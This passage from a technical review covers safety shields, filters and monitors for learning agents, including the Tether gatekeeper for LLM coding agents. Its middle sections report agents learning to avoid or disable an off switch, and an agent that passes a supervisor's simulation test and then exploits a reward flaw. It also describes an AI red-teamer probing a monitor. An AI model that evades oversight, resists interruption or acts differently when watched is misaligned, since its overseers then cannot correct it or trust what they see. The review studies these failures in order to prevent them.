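The solver treats the type of request and the file as unknowns and finds a solution, a request to write to a file in "reports", so the proposal goes beyond the limit. If the agent changes the proposal to cover only reading, the conditions contradict each other, and the solver can prove that the proposal allows no request beyond the limit. The proof covers every possible request, so nobody has to test them one by one, but it does not show that the company chose a sensible limit.

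Whether the gatekeeper should allow an action sometimes depends on what the agent did earlier. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that is allowed to upload a status report to an outside website. If the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report, the same upload command that was harmless before would leak the inventory.

Their system, Tether, handles this by labelling data. The inventory starts out labelled "sensitive" and the report "public". When the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report becomes "sensitive". A rule that allows only public files to be uploaded then permits the first upload and blocks the second, even if the agent passes the data through several other files in between.

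Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back any network requests, rather than predicting from the command's text what it will do. It records the operations the command requests from the operating system and translates them into 11 types of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

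Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved seven properties of it in the proof assistant Lean. They used a language model to write the proofs, which Lean checked. One property is that secret data never enter the agent's working memory if none are there at the start. Another is that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted material cannot gain extra privileges. The proofs hold for any sequence of allowed actions, of any length.

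But the proofs cover the 11 types of action and depend on Tether translating each command correctly. Sistla and colleagues could test the translation but not prove it correct. They generated random tasks with known answers and had another AI try to defeat the system. The AI's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the faults it exposed.

They also replayed recorded agent runs from two collections of realistic programming tasks, and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge commands:

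| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% (344 of 344) | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could model every action, and because Sistla and colleagues had used runs from the same collections to refine the policy. They also report that 28% of the runs in one collection and 22% in the other require a judgement about what the content means, which no formal monitor can make.

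Both tools control what an agent does after its developers have trained and deployed it. A refusal may lead the agent to try something else, but it does not change the underlying language model. NVIDIA describes agents that add new skills while they run. OpenShell can restrict which skills they install, but this does not change the training method either. If developers used the same tools during training, the refusals would become part of the experience the agent learns from.

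## What does outside control do to the agent's learning?

An agent whose shield prevents every crash never experiences one, which supporters of outside control consider an advantage because the agent spends its time on actions that might be worth taking. Alshiekh and colleagues report that their shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every experiment, and usually learned faster. But according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), most researchers believe that strict safety constraints interfere with learning and limit how good the final policy can be. Another worry is that the agent comes to depend on the control and is dangerous without it.

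Much depends on what the learning algorithm records when the control overrides the agent.

### What to record for a replaced action

This question arises only with a post-shield, because a pre-shielded agent never chooses a forbidden action. Suppose the water tank from the earlier example is at 96 litres with the valve closed. The agent tries to open the valve, the shield keeps it closed, and the agent receives a reward of 5 for low energy use. The agent can record that keeping the valve closed earned 5, but it also needs a score for trying to open the valve.

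Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to score the attempt. The designers can punish it, for example with a score of −10, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever flooding anything. Or they can give it the same score of 5 as "keep closed". "Open" and "keep closed" then look equally good to the agent at 96 litres, so it has no reason to prefer the safe one.

The shield has to stay on after training in both cases. An agent that received credit may keep trying to open the valve, which is harmless only while the shield corrects it. Punishment makes this less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. For example, the agent may never have tried to open the valve at 97 litres, and so may never have been punished for it.

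Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to record an override:

| Name | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| naive | the agent's choice | the reward received |
| adaption penalty | the agent's choice | the reward received, minus a penalty |
| safe action | the action carried out | the reward received |
| both | one entry for each action | a penalty for the agent's choice only |

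The naive method causes particular trouble with controls that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, as barrier filters do. If a robot may approach a wall at no more than 2 metres per second, then requests for 3, 5 and 50 all become 2 and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Many algorithms improve a policy by making small changes that raise the reward, but a small change to a request for 50 leaves the reward the same. One remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the distance between the requested action and the safe one.

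### Why learning can still converge

Several learning algorithms are proven to find the best policy in any ordinary MDP, given enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that these proofs still apply with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form a new MDP. In the new MDP, trying to open the valve at 96 litres has the same effect as keeping it closed.

Krasowski and colleagues write this out for any control that replaces actions. A safe action a leads to state s′ with the usual probability p(s′ | s, a). For an unsafe action, the probability becomes

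Σ π(ã | s) p(s′ | s, ã),

where π(ã | s) is the probability that the control substitutes the safe action ã. The reward changes in the same way.

One of the argument's two conditions is that the control must choose its substitutes by a fixed rule. The rule may involve chance and may depend on the state and the agent's request, but it must not change over time. So if a control learns its environment model as it goes, the argument applies only once the control's limits stop changing.

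The other condition is that the agent observes the shield's state as well as the environment's. For the water tank, this includes how long the valve has been in its present position. Otherwise, the agent would get different results from the same action in what looks like the same state. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the agent does not need to observe the shield's state if the rule restricts only the present state and the latest observation determines the abstraction's state.

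The agent converges to the best policy available with the shield on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* adds that this is also the best of all safe policies, provided that the shield prevents every violation and blocks nothing else. The agent doesn't need to know about the shield, but the same shield must stay in place after training. This result is good evidence against the claim that constraints always limit the final policy. However, a shield that uses a rough abstraction also blocks some safe actions, and the proof doesn't establish how long learning takes.

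### What the learning curves show

In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In some versions, it submitted three ranked actions at each step. If all three were unsafe, it could update four scores at once, one for each rejected action and one for the action that replaced them.

On the 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. The robots that submitted a single action or received penalties learned a worse one. On the 9 × 9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a robot with large penalties in place of a shield, and it never reached the top score. A shielded robot that ranked three actions did, and it learned faster than the unshielded robots.

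Results elsewhere were more mixed. The shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one, but the shield made no difference to the score in *Seaquest*. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield all found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

Part of the speed-up in the grid worlds may come from the extra updates. An unshielded robot updates one score per step, while a shielded one updates at least two whenever the shield corrects it. The experiments do not separate this effect from the benefit of having fewer bad options.

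Pranger and Könighofer found a similar pattern on a slippery grid with lava, using shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but kept falling in throughout training.

### Replacing, projecting or masking

In the broadest comparison, Krasowski and colleagues tested three ways to keep an agent's actions safe. If the robot near the wall chooses a speed of 5 and the limit is 2, *replacement* substitutes a safe speed, picked at random or by a fallback controller. *Projection* substitutes the nearest safe speed, which is 2. *Masking* keeps the agent from choosing an unsafe speed at all. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues did this by shrinking the agent's whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range.

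The experiments tested the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor steady in the air. They used five learning algorithms (counting two versions of PPO separately) with ten random seeds each, so every average covers 50 training runs. Each run lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor.

No agent with a control broke the safety rule in any run, whereas the unprotected agents were still breaking it after their learning had levelled off. The agents with a control started with higher rewards and learned about as fast as the unprotected ones, or faster. On the quadrotor, replacement led to the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection always puts the agent at the edge of what is safe, where it often has fewer safe actions at the next step and may have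 almost none after a few unsafe requests in a row.

The method of recording overrides also affected the results. For both replacement and projection, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and beat the average for the unprotected agents. Recording the safe action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. The harm was clearest for PPO, which is designed to learn from data generated by its own current policy.

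Penalties therefore helped on Krasowski and colleagues' two tasks but hurt on Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid. One possible reason is that an upright pendulum and a hovering quadrotor are far from danger when they are doing their job well, so learning to keep away from the limit does not hurt their performance. But the best path across a grid may pass close to an opponent. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks.

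### When the agent learns to avoid the control

A person with a stop button can also distort what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important and earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. Half of its trips earn no reward, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. If it could disable the button, it might learn to do that instead.

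*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that installing a kill switch is easy, but training an agent that does not learn to avoid it is difficult. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, it learns the policy that would be best without further interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on a single term in its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two basic model-free algorithms. After each step, they move the score of the action taken towards a target:

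- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest score of any action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the score of the action that the agent actually takes next)

Here r is the reward, and γ is the weight given to later rewards.

A small case, adapted from Orseau and Armstrong's proof, shows the effect. A robot in the warehouse can stay there and earn 0.9, or earn 1 by going out to the yard. In the yard it can work for a reward of 1, but half the time somebody makes it stand idle for a reward of 0. Either way, it is back in the warehouse at the next step. With γ = 0.5, the scores in the warehouse settle at these values:

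| Algorithm | Stay | Go out | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.90 | 2.00 | goes out |
| Sarsa | 1.80 | 1.70 | stays |

Q-learning always values being in the yard at the score of "work", the best action there. The interruptions only add data about "stand idle", which doesn't affect the choice. Sarsa averages over what happens in the yard, including the interruptions, so it gives the yard a lower value. The Sarsa robot earns more than the Q-learning robot actually does (1.80 against 1.67), but it has learned to plan around the person who interrupts it.

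This result depends on recording the action the robot actually carried out. If Q-learning recorded each interrupted step as "work", the average reward for working would fall to 0.5. The robot would then get the same scores as with Sarsa and stay in the warehouse. The choice between the naive and safe-action methods can therefore also determine whether the agent learns to avoid the control.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by using the action that the agent's own policy would have picked next, even when somebody has overridden it. They prove that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa are safely interruptible, but only if the agent can still try every action in every state repeatedly, so interruptions must sometimes fail. In one of their schedules, an interruption may fail with probability 1/√n on the agent's nth visit to a state, which is 10% on the 100th visit and 1% on the 10,000th. A warehouse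 manager might accept a stop button that occasionally fails, but that failure rate is too high for a shield meant to keep a car from driving off a cliff. The proof does not cover a shield that blocks the same action every time, because the agent could never try that action.

### Agents whose actions are modified

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to almost any kind of override. It adds one element to the MDP, the probability P(a | π, s) that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because this probability can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent before letting it act.

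One of their experiments does exactly this. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. In reality, it earns 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In simulation, the figures are 0 and 1. Before it acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, at a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy (the average rewards follow from these figures):

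| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, repaired Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| ordinary Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward, without modelling individual steps. Here, this method found a policy that behaves well in the test and exploits the flaw afterwards. An honest agent would have earned 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring agents may be the best ones to have, because their attempts to exploit the flaw are obvious to the supervisor.

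Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In one of another pair of tests, an agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky that earned a small reward but made its later moves erratic. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases if they decide which changes the algorithm should treat as overrides and which as part of the environment.

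All of these tests used tiny environments. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every algorithm can be made safely interruptible, and give methods that search directly for a good policy as an example of those that might not be.

### Taking the shield away

Despite Alshiekh and colleagues' warning, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that designers may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. Designers may want to do this for practical reasons. For example, a barrier filter for a team of robots needs every robot's position and intended action. For 20 robots, its calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between two decisions.

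In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used such a filter while training simulated robots to cross an arena, then removed the filter. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision, both in the training setup of three robots and four obstacles and in a more crowded arena with 16 robots and two obstacles.

| Training method | 3 robots | 16 robots |
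|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

SAC, a widely used algorithm, looks for the actions with the highest scores, and action aliasing can give unsafe requests high scores. The robots trained with SAC had been perfectly safe in training only because the filter kept correcting them. IQL learns only from actions that the robots carried out, which removes most of this problem. But the filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no experience of escaping one.

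*Distillation* fills this gap. A program generates situations in which robots are close to an obstacle or to each other and heading towards it, calculates what the filter would do, and trains the policy to copy that, so no real robot has to get into such a situation. Distillation alone was safest in the crowded arena, but it can only imitate the filter and a simple reference controller. Its robots also reached fewer of their goals there (92.6%, against 99.6% for IQL with distillation).

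Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, CBF-RL, which penalizes robots for approaching obstacles and for needing correction. CBF-RL worked almost as well with a single robot, but much worse with three robots that could sense only their surroundings. The three robots had collisions in up to 44% of episodes, and they reached hardly any of their goals in the arenas with four obstacles.

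Gadipudi and colleagues' own robots had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with the same limited sensing, though their true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 600 episodes. Robots that observed the whole arena collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded training setting. In 17 of 18 flights with real drones and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound for robots that control their speed directly. If the policy never breaks the barrier condition by more than ν, a robot can cross its safety margin by at most ν/α, however long it runs. With ν at 0.1 metres per second and α at 2, that is 5 centimetres. But ν is known only for situations like those used in distillation. For robots that control their acceleration, which is more realistic, they rely on tests.

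Other researchers would keep the control. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter during and after training, so that the agent learns tactics that rarely trigger it. Adding a filter only after training can also cause problems. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a barrier filter added to robots that had learned tasks from demonstrations often pushed them into unfamiliar positions from which they struggled to recover. The robots had a 51% higher success rate in simulation with a filter that only slowed them along their planned path.

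### What would settle the dispute

Supporters of shields have mostly measured reward with the shield on, and those results favour shields, at least in small tasks with a good model. The strongest evidence that agents depend on a control comes from tests with the filter off. A fair comparison would train the same algorithm on the same task without a control, with a control under each way of recording overrides, and with distillation. Every agent would get the same number of updates per step. If the shielded agents still learned faster, the benefit would have to come from removing bad options.

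The researchers would then test every agent with the control on, with it off, and with a stricter or looser control in its place, starting some runs close to danger. These tests need to include the agents trained without a control. SAC's 98.3% collision rate shows that a filter can hide a dangerous policy, but an agent that had learned from real crashes might also collide often. That agent would also have caused many accidents during training, so the comparison should count them.

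Researchers need a separate test to find out whether agents learn to resist control. They could give large neural-network agents a way to disable the control for a small penalty, and vary only how the algorithm records overrides. If the agents that record the action carried out left the control alone, as Q-learning did in the small grid, designers could prevent resistance by choosing a suitable training method. If they disabled it anyway, results from small environments would be a poor guide to the systems that most need controlling.

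## What happens when the environment model is wrong?

In most of the tests described so far, the control had an accurate environment model because the engineers could copy it from the simulator. The guarantees depend on the model being accurate, and engineers can't copy it this way outside a simulator.

The 100-litre water tank can illustrate the main ways in which a model fails:

| What goes wrong | Example |
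|---|---|
| Missing behaviour | A worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, and the model allows at most 2 |
| Wrong probabilities | The outflow pipe blocks one day in 50, and the model gives one in 1,000 |
| Poor sensing | Foam on the water makes the gauge read 5 litres too low |
| Delay | The gauge reading is a second old |
| Unfamiliar situation | The control learned its model in summer, and now there is ice in the pipes |

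A worst-case shield doesn't use probabilities, so wrong ones do it no harm. It has no protection against the other faults.

After an accident it can be hard to tell which fault came first, because different faults can lead to collisions that look the same. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, traces information from the sensors through the model and the plan to the action, and attributes the accident to the earliest safety-relevant fault. For example, a late sensor reading is a fault in the data, but if the reading is current and the model misinterprets it, the fault is in the model's estimate of the present state.

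### How a shield fails when its abstraction is false

Suppose the worn valve is closed and the tank holds 93 litres. The shield lets the agent open the valve, and a second later the gauge reads 96. The abstraction rules out a rise of more than 2 litres in a second, so the game passes into its paradise state, which counts as a win for the agent's side whatever happens next. From then on, the shield blocks nothing. Closing the valve at once would still prevent an overflow, though this would break the three-second rule. The shield doesn't require the agent to close the valve, and would let it stay open until the tank overflowed.

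The game is defined this way because, if the environment's player could make any move, the agent's side could never be sure of winning and the algorithm would find no shield. But as a result, even a brief sensor glitch, such as a jump from 50 litres to 60 and back, would disable the shield permanently.

The algorithm includes no alarm, but engineers can easily add one. The game already enters the paradise state when the environment doesn't match the model, so they can have that state trigger a fallback controller.

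Such an alarm may come too late, like the model monitor's on the wet road. If the valve let in 7 litres a second, the first odd reading would be 100 litres, and the tank would already be overflowing. The alarm also misses faults that leave the readings consistent with each other. With foam on the water, every rise and fall in the readings fits the abstraction, and the agent may open the valve at a reading of 93 litres when the tank holds 98.

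### Tracking every state the agent might be in

If engineers know what the sensors can't distinguish, they can build that knowledge into the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, does this for partially observable MDPs, in which the agent's observation may fit several states.

The shield keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in. After each action, it replaces every state on the list with all the states that could follow, then deletes those that don't fit the new observation. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the agent could still avoid disaster from every state on the resulting list.

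In one task, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles and is unsure of its exact position. An unshielded agent gave its highest score, 784, to a step south. This was a good move from most of its possible positions, but from one it risked a collision with a penalty of 1,000. The shield blocks such a step even if the agent is very unlikely to be in the bad position.

This works without probabilities, because whether a list is safe depends only on which states are on it. As with an ordinary shield's abstraction, extra transitions in the model don't undermine the guarantee if the rule only forbids bad states. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the model's transitions must match the real ones exactly, since the model's only route to the goal might use a transition that doesn't exist. Twenty states can form more than a million lists, so Carr and colleagues use a logic solver to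 avoid going through them one by one.

No shielded agent broke the rule in tests on six grid tasks with five learning algorithms. On the obstacle grid, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without the shield, but reached the goal after about 47 with it. In a task where a faster robot chased the agent, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the exit from about 1% to 8%. Giving some unshielded agents the list of possible states as an extra input also helped them learn, though less than the shield did, and they could still break the rule.

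The shield's model was correct in these tests. Carr and colleagues warn that a shielded agent may break the rule if the model has the wrong transitions. Engineers can sometimes detect this error because the list becomes empty when an observation fits none of the listed states. But if something unforeseen moves the agent to a state that looks like one on the list, the list still fits the observation even though it omits the true state.

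Tracking possible states can also handle a known delay. If the gauge reading is a second old, the list has to contain every level the tank could have reached since. With the valve open, the tank could already hold 99 litres when the gauge reads 97. The original shield would let the agent leave the valve open, and the level could reach 101. A shield that allows for the delay has to close the valve at a reading of 96 rather than the original's 98.

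### Filters that rely on a neural world model

All of this requires someone to list the states. Nobody has such a list for wax melting in a pan or an egg sliding off a spatula, so some researchers let a neural network learn the environment model from camera images. A typical safety filter then works as follows:

1. An *encoder* compresses each image into a short series of numbers, called a *latent*.
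2. A second network predicts the next latent from the present one and an action.
3. A classifier, which the researchers train on examples labelled safe or unsafe, gives each latent a score r. A negative score means failure.
4. The filter estimates the worst score that lies ahead if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. In symbols, Q(z, a) = min{r, max Q(z′, a′)}, where z is the present latent, z′ the predicted next one, and the maximum is over the next action a′.
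5. If Q is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action with the highest Q.

This is reachability analysis on a learned model, and Q has the same role as the remaining distance V in the braking car example. But the filter's decision depends only on the latent, so if a safe and a dangerous situation produce the same latent, the filter makes the same decision for both.

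### Hazards the camera doesn't show

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested such filters on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter whose world model used both an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

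In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

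Ordinary accuracy could have hidden the problem with the wax. A simple classifier using the camera's latent representation was right in 87% of cases, but its accuracy was only 63% with safe and unsafe cases weighted equally. Kim and colleagues prefer to estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes. For the wax, they estimated that an ordinary camera image removes 22% of this uncertainty and an infrared image removes 80%.

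They also tried using the camera alone. For the wax, they trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than the infrared filter and at more varied temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still couldn't estimate the wax's temperature.

The threshold for the rice was stricter and was chosen using recorded spills. Rice then spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle, with or without the touch sensor, close to the target of 12%. But when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter allowed pouring in only 18% of trials with the camera alone, compared with 60% with the touch sensor.

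### Confident predictions that are wrong

Another idea is to stop the agent whenever the model's predictions become too uncertain. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty by training several predictors on the same data and checking how much their predictions differ. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on the type of world model used in Dreamer, a family of learning agents.

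The researchers used four simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole and making a two-legged figure run, with five training runs for each. From every run, they picked ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states. They had the model make ten 50-step predictions from each state, then carried out the same actions in the simulator to see where the body actually went.

Starting from unfamiliar states, the predictors disagreed strongly at first, as they should. Their disagreement then quickly fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the predictions drifting towards situations that were common in training. Once a prediction reaches such a situation, all the predictors agree on what comes next, even though the real body is in a different state. Their evidence for the drift is a set of plots,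 which they describe as observations rather than definitive findings.

The model also predicted too much reward, probably because its predictions drifted towards mostly successful situations. By contrast, models that predict positions and speeds directly tend to fail visibly, with erratic predictions and high disagreement.

Some safety filters use the same measure as Berger and colleagues, who did not test a filter themselves. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a robot-arm filter that treats high disagreement as a hazard in itself. In simulation and on the real arm, it steered away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. Reachability analysis counts a path as unsafe if any point on it is unsafe, so one uncertain step should be enough to reject a plan, even if the disagreement falls later.

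Plans that start from familiar states are a greater problem. In Berger and colleagues' tests, the error also grew over 50 steps from these states, but the disagreement stayed low throughout, so the filter would not catch it. Predictions from familiar states stayed accurate when the model received a new image at every step. This supports looking only a few steps ahead, but a short look-ahead also allowed the ghosts to surround the shielded Pac-Man player.

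### Calibrated margins

Most of the newer remedies use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a safety margin from past errors. Suppose a filter uses a neural network to give each proposed action a danger score, and refuses any action that scores at or above a threshold. The engineers collect 598 hazardous actions that were not in the training data and set the threshold at the 11th lowest of their scores. If the next hazard comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the filter has at most an 11/599 chance of accepting it, or about 1.8%. This limit holds even if the network is badly trained, although a bad network will refuse more safe actions.

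These figures come from Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, who examined what such a guarantee leaves out. In their simulation, a ball rolls through a maze with a block in a random place. The block appears only in the camera images, while the ball's position and speed come from separate sensors. They compared filters based on three different latents, each with a target of accepting 2% of hazards:

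| Latent | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| From a world model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| From a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters stayed close to the target overall, but the first accepted about one in seven of the hazards that the block caused, because its latent representation had left out the block. Mootz and colleagues showed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate encoder did in 86% of pairs.

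Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder reduced the collision rate to 7%. The other two filters had even fewer collisions, partly because they often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, put the margin around the predictions instead. They measure the model's one-step prediction errors on data held back from training, then use them to draw a region around each new prediction that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. These regions form a tube around the planned path, and the planner accepts a plan only if the whole tube is safe and stays within familiar latent states. To keep the total error probability to 5% over 20 steps, each step is allowed only 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration samples.

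In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. It stayed within this limit in 94% of runs with the margins and 31% without them. When two arms moved a rope around an obstacle, the figures were 100% and 69%. In a third task, every run was safe both with and without the margins. With only 35 runs per task, a perfect score is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

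*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) treats the errors of a whole run as one sample, so it does not need to divide the risk among the steps. But calibration then requires recordings of the true state, which are often unavailable outside a laboratory.

A margin can also help when the same action has several plausible outcomes. An egg may slide off a spatula or flip over, depending on how oily the surface is. A filter that averages over these outcomes may miss the danger. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) use a second network to search for the worst outcome within a calibrated distance of the prediction, and choose actions that remain safe even if that outcome occurs.

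In a simulated task where a robot slid one block onto another, with varying weight and friction, one control policy failed 54% of the time. Adding an ordinary filter made no difference, while the proposed filter reduced failures to 19%. The proposed filter also had to exclude unfamiliar latents from its search. Without that restriction, it became so pessimistic that the robot never completed the task and still failed 43% of the time. In a test with real fried eggs, the proposed filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

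Calibration assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, but planning tends to make them differ. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, but a planner favours actions that the model overrates. Wang and colleagues make the same point about uncertainty estimates, which can be right on average and wrong for the plans the planner selects. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that searching for bad outcomes also moves predictions away from the calibration data, and that the search can't find outcomes the model never learned. While an agent is still learning, its choices keep changing, which weakens the assumption further.

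*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead presents a filter that adjusts to the prediction errors it measures while running. The filter improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but it reacts only after the predictions have started to go wrong, and it has no formal guarantee.

### Which faults show up in time?

A warning is useful only if it comes while the agent still has a safe action. By that standard, the faults differ widely:

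| Fault | What can reveal it | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing behaviour | One event that the model excludes | Only if the first such event is mild |
| Wrong probabilities | A count over many attempts | Usually not for rare accidents |
| Poor sensing | A different kind of sensor | Yes, if the sensors are compared all the time |
| Delay | Time stamps on the readings | Yes, if the clocks are right |
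| Unfamiliar situation | Disagreement between predictors | Often at the first step, less reliably later |
| Hazard missing from the latent | Test scenes that differ only in the hazard | Only before the agent starts work |

Engineers can test the model early, where mistakes are harmless, to find some of the behaviour it leaves out. For example, the tank's operators can open the valve at 50 litres and watch how fast the level rises.

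### What a learned model would have to pass

Low prediction error isn't enough to support a guarantee. Wang and colleagues cite work in which better one-step predictions did not reliably come with better control. They propose looking for errors that change a safety decision, such as whether a plan passes or which plan ranks safest. They also report that few studies follow an error all the way from the prediction to its consequences.

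For a test to be convincing, the engineers would first have to freeze the model, the filter and the threshold, and list the hazards and conditions that the guarantee is meant to cover. For each hazard, they would build pairs of scenes like those in the maze and establish the truth with an instrument that the model doesn't use, such as an infrared camera for the wax. The planner itself would choose the actions while the filter was on, and harmless stand-ins would replace anything dangerous. Some runs would start in unfamiliar states, and all would last for the full period that the filter predicts.

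The engineers would then count, separately for each hazard, how many dangerous actions the filter let through. An overall rate would have hidden the missing block. To conclude with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 2% of the cases of one hazard, they would need to see it catch 149 in a row. To conclude that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 in a row. The wax experiment's 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

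Any change to the model or the environment would require a new test, which is a heavy burden if the model keeps learning. The scientists who found that ethylbenzene did not react with the Moerdijk catalyst were right about the catalyst they tested, but their result might not hold for a different one.

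## Does the written rule say what people want?

Even with an accurate environment model, a control enforces only the rule its designers wrote. They may have chosen a language that can't express what they meant, made a mistake in the formula, or overlooked a danger.

### What the languages can express

Most shields use LTL, but related languages can express other things:

| Language | What it describes | Example |
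|---|---|---|
| LTL | Endless sequences | G(not flat): the battery never runs flat |
| LTLf | Sequences that end | F(home): the robot gets home before the run ends |
| LDLf | Repeating patterns in sequences that end | [(true; true)*] rest: the pump rests at every second step |
| Signal temporal logic (STL) | Measured quantities and time limits | G[0,60](temperature < 72): the wax stays below 72°C for 60 seconds |
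| LTL with arithmetic | Comparisons between changing numbers | G(outflow ≤ inflow): no more flows out than in |

De Giacomo and colleagues use LTLf and LDLf for their restraining bolts. The "f" stands for "finite", which suits training that runs in episodes. LDLf borrows the notation of regular expressions, which programmers use to search text for patterns. It can express everything LTLf can, and also rules that depend on counting, such as resting at every second step and doing anything in between.

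An LTL formula can refer to a temperature only through a statement such as "too hot", which somebody has to define outside the formula. An STL formula includes the temperature threshold and the time limit, so readers can question them.

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends shields to rules with arithmetic. The method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations are possible. For example, if x and y are whole numbers and x is below 10, "y > 9" and "y ≤ x" can't both be true. An ordinary shield algorithm can then handle the resulting true-or-false rule.

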